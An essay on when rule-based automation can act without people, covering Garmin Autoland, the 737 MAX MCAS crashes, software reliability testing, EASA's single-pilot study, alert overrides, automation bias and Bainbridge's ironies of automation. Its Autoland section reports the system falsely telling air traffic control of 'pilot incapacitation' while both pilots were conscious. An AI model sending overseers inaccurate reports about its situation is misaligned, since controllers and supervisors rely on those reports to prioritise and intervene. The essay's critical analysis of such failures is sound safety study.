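Garmin Autoland can fly the rest of a trip, whereas Auto GCAS flies for only a few seconds. Regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020. It is for small aircraft, many of which have only one pilot. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or if the cabin loses pressure and nobody intervenes. The program chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

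Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency system engaged. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* says that the system first descends to 15,000 feet and begins the landing sequence if the pilots do not act. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

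On the way, a synthetic voice told the control tower that the aircraft had "pilot incapacitation" and would land in 19 minutes. Both pilots were conscious. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they left the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over. The operator also said the system is all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not easily turn off its announcements while it flew the aircraft.

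The program had detected a loss of pressure and a lack of pilot action, and its rules treated the two together as incapacitation. That assumption is sensible for deciding whether to land, since a wrong guess has minor consequences, but the program also reported incapacitation to the controller, which was false. The tower cleared the runway and emergency crews turned out. This did no harm that day, but a controller handling two emergencies at once might have given priority to the wrong aircraft.

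The US Federal Aviation Administration said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. Neither seems to have published findings since, so most of what is known about events in the cockpit comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending its pilots' decision.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts only one real activation. One success in one attempt is very little evidence of reliability, so confidence in the system has to rest mostly on its certification tests. The pilots near Denver were also supervising, so the landing did not test how the system performs when nobody can step in. But when a lone pilot collapses, the passengers' alternative is usually a crash, and even a moderately reliable system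 would be much better than that.

### MCAS and the single sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct for this. If the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

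The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected with the switches on his control column, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times in all. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed soon after take-off on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

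MCAS applied its rule correctly in both 737 MAX crashes. Neither aircraft was in danger of stalling, but the program had no way to detect this. A person with the same reading could have checked the other sensor, the airspeed or the horizon.

Boeing limited each MCAS activation to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, but this did not limit the total movement over repeated activations. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, and move the stabiliser up to another 2.5 degrees. Two activations without correction would move the stabiliser roughly to the end of its range.

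Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals but assumed that crews would recognise the problem within seconds and cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A crew had cut the power on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the first crash, with a third pilot in the cockpit. The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

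### Four conditions for acting alone

Boeing repaired MCAS by giving it features that the more successful programs already had. The comparison suggests four conditions for letting rules act without a person:

1. A few reliable measurements are enough to determine the right action.
2. There is a known safe state that the program can reach when something goes wrong.
3. The program's action is bounded, both at each step and in total.
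4. Something independent of the program can detect or correct a mistake.

| Program | Main measurements | Safe state | Limit on action | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCare/PS | Breathing rate and volume, carbon dioxide | More help from the ventilator | Gradual pressure changes; cannot remove the tube | Ventilator alarms, staff |
| MD-Logic | Glucose | A preset insulin rate, for a while | Limits on the pump | Patient or carer, blood test |
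| Sedasys | Oxygen, breathing, responsiveness | Drug off, extra oxygen | Could only lower the dose by itself | Clinician in the room |
| Auto GCAS | Position, motion, terrain map | A wings-level climb | One short manoeuvre | Pilot's override |
| Autoland | Position, cabin pressure, pilot's inputs | Stopped on a runway | Controls the whole flight | Pilot, if conscious |
| MCAS, original version | One angle sensor | Switched off | Each movement limited, but not the total | Pilots, with no explanation of the fault |

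Having few measurements is an advantage only if they are enough to determine the answer. MCAS could not determine from one sensor reading whether the aircraft was near a stall, and Sedasys could not determine from low blood pressure what was wrong with a patient.

The reliability of an automatic system can also depend on things outside the machine. In November 2011 a Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich, guided by a radio beam that marks the centre of the runway. Aerossurance's *B777 in Autoland Mode Left Runway When Another Aircraft Interfered* (2018) explains that the crew had not told the controllers the landing was automatic, so the controllers let another aircraft take off, and it disturbed the beam. After touching down, the 777 veered off one side of the runway, crossed back over it and stopped on the grass on the other side. This could happen without any fault on board, because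 the system's measurements relied on people following the procedure that keeps the beam clear.

A safe state matters most when the program detects a fault it cannot diagnose. If two sensors disagree, the program can detect that one is wrong but not which. The new MCAS can switch itself off because a 737 MAX flies acceptably without it in nearly all conditions. A program landing an aircraft cannot switch itself off at 50 feet, so it needs a third sensor to show which one is wrong, or enough height to climb away.

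People can easily overestimate how independent a check is. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors will fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, both will fail about once in 10 million flights, or 1,000 times as often.

Autoland fits the third condition poorly because it takes over everything from navigation to braking. The argument for using it is that nobody better may be available, as on a submarine with no doctor. It would need much stronger safeguards to replace a healthy pilot.

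Six programs are also a small sample, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the results are known. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a mistake stays small than for predicting whether a program or a person will perform better. In Australia, SmartCare met all four and still did no better than good nurses.

### How much of the job qualifies?

Airline pilots spend much of their working time on tasks that meet the conditions. Instruments measure height, speed and heading, and designers duplicate the important ones. In cruise, a pilot has ample time to disconnect a malfunctioning autopilot. Automatic landing also meets the conditions at airports that protect the radio guidance beam from interference. So do some emergency manoeuvres, including those to avoid terrain or other aircraft, although a collision-avoidance command can conflict with an air traffic controller's instruction.

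Many rarer emergencies do not meet these conditions. On Qantas 32, the measurements were in doubt, and the crew had to decide which to believe. The only safe state US Airways 1549 could reach was a landing on a river that no procedure named. Autoland can choose an airport, but its rules work only if the aircraft still responds to its controls, and United 232 no longer did.

Rule-based programs do very little of a surgeon's work without a person. The medical programs above took over tasks from nurses, anaesthetists and diabetes specialists. Laser eye surgery is one of the better surgical examples. The surgeon measures the eye and approves a plan, and a program then controls the laser as it removes tissue from the cornea in a calculated pattern while a camera tracks the eye. If the eye moves too far, the laser stops, and the treatment can be paused for a few seconds. The robot that mills bone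 for an artificial hip similarly follows a fixed plan.

Removing a gallbladder meets almost none of the conditions. One of the most feared errors is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. Inflammation can make the two look alike, and no single measurement distinguishes them. A cut takes a second and cannot be undone. Stopping is sometimes dangerous, such as just after an artery tears, so a program would have to detect when it was safe to stop.

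Splitting a job into narrow tasks also creates the work of coordinating them. For example, one program might sedate a patient in intensive care while another weans the patient from the ventilator. If the first keeps the patient slightly too drowsy, the patient breathes weakly and the second maintains the ventilator's support. Because neither program has a rule about the other, both could stay within their limits for days while the patient made no progress. A nurse who saw both screens might turn down the sedative.

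Someone also has to keep unsuitable cases out of a narrow task. The Sedasys trial excluded patients with sleep apnoea or severe obesity and anyone whose procedure seemed likely to last more than 45 minutes. The machine's five measurements could not have shown any of this. A clinic using it without an anaesthetist would still have needed someone to identify the patients it was not designed for.

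## What it would take to show that a replacement is safe

Safety means how often and how badly a system harms people in use. It differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and from correctness, which in computing means that a program meets its specification.

Showing that a replacement is safe requires measuring how much harm its errors cause as well as how often it makes them. Suppose two programs each diagnose 10,000 patients. The first diagnoses 95% of them correctly, and one in 100 of its errors causes a serious injury. The second diagnoses 98% correctly, but one in ten of its errors does. The first program makes 500 errors and seriously injures five patients, while the second makes 200 errors and seriously injures 20. A program can also be dangerous when it does what its designers specified, as the flight-control software MCAS did in the two 737 MAX crashes.

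The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit. The claim that a surgical program "is safe" is too vague to test, but a hospital could test whether fewer than one in 1,000 adults die within 30 days of a planned gallbladder removal by the program.

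### A program and its model of the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a mathematical proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

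Smith's argument starts from how people write programs. They first model the problem, including some features of the world and leaving out the rest. One of his examples is a program that gives patients a drug. Its designers have to model the patient, the drug, the rate of absorption, and the balance between benefit and toxicity. They might treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. They would probably ignore the patient's taste in music. They have to leave things out because nobody could work with a model that included everything. But the drug goes into a real patient, and anything the designers left out can still affect what happens.

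A proof of correctness can show that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. Both use the same model, so the proof can't show that the model is right. If the specification says 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, a proof can show that the program will give 350 milligrams to a 70-kilogram patient and 700 milligrams to a 140-kilogram patient. But the right dose may depend on body surface area instead. By a common formula, surface area rises with the square root of weight in people of the same height, so if 350 milligrams suits the lighter patient, a 140-kilogram patient of the same height needs only about 495. The program would then give the heavier patient about 40% too much, even though the proof is valid.

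Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs demonstrations of "relative consistency". He held that there was no theory of how a model relates to the world, although systems commonly fail because the two don't match. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by egdaylight, likewise writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

Smith accepted that trying to construct a proof is still useful, because it forces designers to spell out their model, which often exposes mistakes. Proof tools have improved a great deal since 1985, but his argument does not depend on how large a program they can handle. He also thought some subjects suit modelling better than others. His examples of relatively well-defined ones include bacteremia, the subject of MYCIN's first evaluations, and the paths of aircraft approaching an airport.

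### Checking a set of rules

Builders of expert systems can check a knowledge base without proving anything about the whole program. For example, a set of rules might choose a dose from the patient's weight (under 50 kilograms, 50 to 80, or over 80) and kidney function (normal or reduced). A checking program can list all six combinations and report any that no rule covers, such as a patient under 50 kilograms with reduced kidney function. It can also find two rules that give different doses for the same patient, a rule that can never apply, and rules that depend on one another in a circle. Duplicate rules also matter in a program like MYCIN, because it could count the same evidence twice.

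If the builders had forgotten about kidney function altogether, only three combinations would remain, the rules would cover all of them, and the check would find no gaps. This knowledge base would be worse than one that lacks a rule for a single combination, but it would pass because the check can only find missing combinations of terms that somebody put into the model.

Test suites, such as the stored cases that Myers's team reran on INTERNIST-1, have a related weakness. A specialist has to decide the expected answers. If the same specialist wrote the rules, a mistaken belief about a drug will probably appear in both the rules and the answers, and the program will pass.

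Running the program in a simulator may not help with this either. Smith argues that a simulation tests a program only against a model, because the simulator's designers also had to decide what to include. If the designers of an early-warning simulator had not thought of the moon, they would not have included it.

### Three thousand operations without a death

To find out how well a model fits the world, somebody has to use the program and count what goes wrong. When harm is rare, this takes very many trials.

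If each operation has the same chance p of a fatal failure, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for software that processes a series of inputs. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

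(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. The formula is less accurate for very small samples. For MYCIN's ten meningitis cases, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

If patients and surgeons would tolerate one death in 1,000 operations, a surgical expert system would need to perform 3,000 operations without a death to show that it meets this standard. Twenty hospitals that each perform 500 such operations a year could do this in about four months. If one patient died, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 operations.

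A program that only just met the standard, with a true death rate of one in 1,000, would have a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 3,000 operations without a death. A program ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Comparing the program directly with surgeons takes even more patients. If both had a death rate of one in 1,000, a trial would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the program's rate was less than twice the surgeons'.

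These numbers are large but feasible for a common operation. The greater difficulty may be ethical, because the early patients bear a risk whose size nobody knows yet. A surgeon could stand by and take over when necessary, but then the trial would measure the safety of the program and the surgeon together. To learn about the program alone, the researchers would have to judge how each operation the surgeon took over would have ended otherwise.

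### Three billion hours in the air

A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

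By the 3/n formula, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example flies about 3.3 million hours a year, so it would need about 900 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the expected wait for one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. It is about 114,000 years with ten copies running continuously, and still 114 years with 10,000.

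Littlewood and Strigini similarly show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at only 50%. An observer who expected a million failure-free hours after the same test would essentially have had to expect them beforehand.

All of this assumes the program stays the same. When engineers fix a fault, they may introduce another, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run after the fix can show that it worked. This is a problem for expert systems, because their rules need regular updates. A surgical program whose rules changed as fast as XCON's might be substantially different by the end of its 3,000-operation trial. Its owners could rely on the old results only if they could show that the changes did not affect the decisions the trial had tested.

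### Needing fewer trials

Engineers have looked for ways to reach high confidence with less testing. One idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested whether failures are unrelated, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Three medical knowledge bases written from the same textbooks would probably share errors too.

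A good record with earlier programs also offers only limited reassurance. If a team's last eight programs all met their safety target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 10% chance that the next one will miss it.

Faster testing is more promising, especially for a program that only gives advice. A flight-control program may process ten inputs every second in service, so testing it at normal speed takes as long as flying. A diagnostic program could work through 3,000 stored cases in minutes. But the hospital would still need 3,000 cases with known outcomes, entered by the kind of staff who would use the program. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which reviews their argument nearly 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. They add that the main doubt is then whether the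 test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right can be trusted.

It may be better to design the whole system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support the figure of one failure in 10,000.

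*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's view, since they deny having set a fixed limit on how much reliability can be shown. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

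### Surgeons and pilots never passed such a test

Defenders of expert systems can reply that nobody asks a surgeon for 3,000 operations without a death before letting her work. A surgeon who has performed 300 without a death has shown only that her death rate is probably below 1%, and newly qualified surgeons have shown less. Smith himself says that we expect people to be reliable, not correct, and count on their judgement when instructions do not fit the situation.

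Hospitals and airlines have decades of records on surgeons and crews as groups, including records of deaths, although these can't prove that any individual is safe. A new expert system has no such record, and every copy of it has the same faults.

The reply does give a good reason to compare programs with people rather than with an ideal. One failure per billion hours is a standard for equipment. Airliners with two pilots have fatal accidents more often than that, and crew errors contribute to many of them. If crews caused one fatal accident in every 10 million flight hours, a program that replaced them would need to fly 30 million hours without one to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly those hours in about nine years. Human surgeons are also known to fail fairly often, so Littlewood and Strigini think a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk,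 partly by operating where a surgeon could not.

### Europe's study of flying with one pilot

Aviation regulators already require supporters of a new arrangement to show that it provides an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study that applied this test to airliners with fewer pilots at the controls.

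Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Automation would take over some of the second pilot's work, such as detecting that the first has become ill. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and its partners assessed the risks by reviewing the literature, interviewing people in the industry, surveying pilots, and running experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*). In the simulators, one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes. Current rules allow a pilot to nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes.

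The study identified several hazards:

- **Incapacitation.** In an earlier experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no equipment that could detect such problems as well as a second pilot. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late, and cargo flights may have no attendants.
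- **Fatigue.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Sleep inertia.** People think less clearly just after waking, for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.
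- **Lost cross-checks.** One pilot who was dealing with a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

The lone pilot also could not leave to use the toilet, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

In one favourable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just finished a period with one pilot at the controls. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part. Even if 100 crews had handled an emergency without a crash, the crash rate in such emergencies could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n formula.

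A companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), considers flights with only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. It cites American records from the 1980s of 51 cases in which an airline pilot became incapacitated, and in all 51 the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. This is good evidence that a second pilot helps, but it probably exaggerates the difference. The figures come from accident data, which could leave out lone pilots who recovered in time to land. With only 51 airline cases, it is also possible that the second pilot would fail to recover the aircraft about 6% of the time.

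EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This means the case for flying with one pilot awake was incomplete, and under EASA's rule the people proposing the change have to complete it. The finding does not prove that the practice is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the study could not estimate how well those systems would work, and a better cockpit might pass the same test.

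EASA now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It says a "smart cockpit", which would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, might eventually support other arrangements if data from normal flights show a safety benefit. Some of those data could accumulate quickly. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation, which probably included severe tiredness, in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a million hours of ordinary flying would provide about 2,000 chances to compare a monitoring system with the pilot in the next seat.

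## Keeping a person in the loop

When nobody can show that a program is safe to run on its own, its makers usually offer to keep a qualified person involved. This is called having a human in the loop, a phrase that covers at least four arrangements. They differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: a person must agree before anything happens | A doctor decides whether to prescribe the drugs MYCIN recommended | The proposal has no effect |
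| Veto: the program acts unless a person stops it | A fighter pilot can override Auto GCAS when it pulls the jet up | The program acts |
| Monitoring: a person watches the program work and looks for faults | Pilots watch the autopilot during the cruise | The program continues, right or wrong |
| Takeover: a person takes control when the program fails or gives up | The captain of Qantas 32 flew by hand after the autopilot disconnected | Nobody is in control |

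When a person must approve each decision, the program only advises, whereas under the other three arrangements it acts under supervision. An inattentive doctor who has to approve a prescription may only delay treatment, but an inattentive pilot can lose the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects. We also can't infer much about one arrangement from another. Doctors who catch most of a program's mistakes when approving each prescription might still miss a fault if the program prescribed by itself all night.

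### What a person might catch

The main argument for keeping a person involved is that people notice things the rules leave out. Patrick Winston, a former president of the American AI association, told Scientific American that expert systems may have rules for what to do but have no common sense. If an error led one to suggest a barrel of penicillin, it could not recognize the dose as absurd, but any nurse would. The system's builder could add a maximum dose, but only after thinking of the problem.

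People can also rethink what the problem is. The captain of United 232 began steering with the throttles, and the Qantas crew questioned a program that had found no way to land. Meehl's broken-leg exception depends on the same ability.

Suppose a program recommends the wrong drug for 2% of patients, and a doctor who reviews its recommendations catches nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.2% of patients would then receive the wrong drug. But this assumes that the doctor really checks every case and never rejects a correct recommendation, and both assumptions are doubtful.

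### The doctor and the oracle

Miller and Masarie, who helped build INTERNIST-1, came to believe that they had given the doctor the wrong role. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of how a program should help with diagnosis, and that this was one reason so few doctors accepted expert systems.

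In the Greek Oracle model, a doctor brings a case to the program, answers its questions and waits for its conclusion. Critics said the model wasted doctors' skill at observing patients and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to a case. Shortliffe agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, although his own MYCIN had worked in much the same way.

Miller also objects that a full INTERNIST-1 consultation took more than an hour, even though clinicians usually need help with only part of a difficult case.

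QMR, the successor, kept the disease profiles but let the doctor choose the question. It offered help at three levels:

- **Textbook.** Within seconds it could list the diseases that most resemble gout, or the findings that best confirm a suspicion of lupus.
- **Limited advice.** A doctor could enter a few findings, such as fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count. QMR then ranked 135 possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart's lining. Alternatively, the doctor could enter a suspected diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and what to check next.
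- **Full consultation.** The program could still analyse a whole case as INTERNIST-1 had.

Using the program to criticise a doctor's diagnosis seems a particularly good way to combine the two. The doctor has to commit to an answer before seeing the program's, and so is less likely to simply adopt it.

However, a toolkit is harder to use than an oracle. When the team demonstrated QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians, even very capable clinicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. The clinicians needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that QMR's sales later faltered because buyers did not get enough of this training.

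Miller and Masarie's criticism is convincing about what doctors find useful, but it doesn't address Mazoué's view that the more accurate party should make the diagnosis, because a doctor may dislike consulting an oracle even if it is usually right.

### What decision support changed

Most programs that advise doctors today are reminders and warnings in electronic records, which are much less ambitious than QMR. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials of such systems, covering about 1.2 million patients. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5.8 percentage points. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so with the program about 45% would, and more than half still would not.

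The trials showed less benefit to patients' health. Thirty of them counted patients who reached a clinical goal, such as a target blood pressure, or avoided a harmful event, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. Some systems improved care far more than others, with gains of 10 to 62 points in the best quarter of trials, but Kwan and colleagues could explain little of the variation.

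A small effect could mean that the rules are not very useful, or that doctors don't follow them. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, quoted by Healthcare Economist, put the overall uptake of decision support at 34.2%, but only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake. Kwan and colleagues found that systems did 4.8 points better if doctors had to give a reason for declining the advice, which suggests that ignored advice accounts for part of the small effect. This compares different trials, though, so something else about those systems may explain the difference.

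These trials tested doctors and programs together. They show that adding a rule-based advisory program usually improves care a little. They can't show how patients would have fared if the program had carried out its own recommendations, because doctors apparently didn't follow most of them.

### Overriding nine alerts in ten

Doctors override drug warnings especially often. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers who checked the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

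*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined a large teaching hospital's most serious category of warning, for drugs that interact very severely. The program issued 38,409 of these alerts between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. If the reviewed cases were typical, pharmacists would have recommended a change in about 1,100 of the roughly 33,900 overrides. The program lacked information about individual patients, such as measurements of their heart rhythm, and it checked for interacting drugs over too long a period.

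A doctor who overrode all of these alerts without reading them would therefore rarely be wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss important warnings too.

Meehl thought people should rarely overrule a formula, but he was considering predictive formulas that weigh several facts. Many drug alerts depend on one or two facts, such as whether two drugs appear on the same list, so the doctor often knows something relevant that the rule doesn't include.

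Most overrides do no harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, which found that doctors were right to override nearly all of them. The reviewers identified seven cases in which a drug harmed a patient. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, reports that a later study by much the same team found inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm.

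Letting people override the alerts clearly helps, because a program that blocked every prescription it flagged would stop thousands of reasonable ones. But people also let some dangerous prescriptions through. Sending fewer false alerts might help, but only 17 of Kwan and colleagues' 122 trials had taken alert fatigue into account, and the systems in those trials did not do significantly better than the rest.

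### Accepting a wrong answer

People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of accepting a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed a response. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes failed.

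When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a related experiment, airline pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after receiving a false message that it was on fire, even though their other indicators were normal. About two thirds later remembered seeing a confirming sign that had not been there.

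In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%.

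Suppose a program suggests the right grade for 90% of scans, and very experienced radiologists respond to it as they did in this experiment. They would be correct on about 82% of the scans where the program was right and 46% of those where it was wrong. That is about 78% overall (0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 46), compared with 90% for the program alone. The radiologists would correct nearly half of the program's errors, but they would make more errors by rejecting correct suggestions. Radiologists often disagree about these grades, so the figures don't show how many cancers they would miss.

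*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was the better performer and worsen them when the AI was.

So keeping a person in charge of a more accurate program can easily make the results worse on ordinary cases, as Mazoué's argument suggests. But these experiments probably contain few cases like United 232, and such cases are the main reason for keeping a person in charge.

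### Bainbridge's ironies

A person who only steps in when something goes wrong has a particularly difficult job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants that also drew examples from flying. She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can, and the operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

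Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator settles the process smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. He may then be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or his own clumsiness is causing the swings. Since something has usually already gone wrong when an operator takes over, he needs to be more skilled than average.

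Taking over from an automatic system also requires an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

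Bainbridge's most serious objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the judgement that the company had already found inadequate.

This objection applies better to a flight-control program than to MYCIN. A doctor has several minutes to read RULE545 and consider whether it suits the patient. Bainbridge recommended that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

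Her other remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should do it. If people have several minutes, they can work out what is wrong. If they have only seconds, the machine must respond, and if nobody can make its response reliable enough, the plant should not exist. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought.

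Bainbridge suggested that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift, or by using a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence. Operators of the most reliable automatic systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

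Much of the paper is reasoning rather than measurement, and Bainbridge does not estimate how often operators fail. But two airline accidents closely match her account.

### Air France 447: taking over in confusion

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall. As its designers intended, the system handed control to the crew when its data became unreliable.

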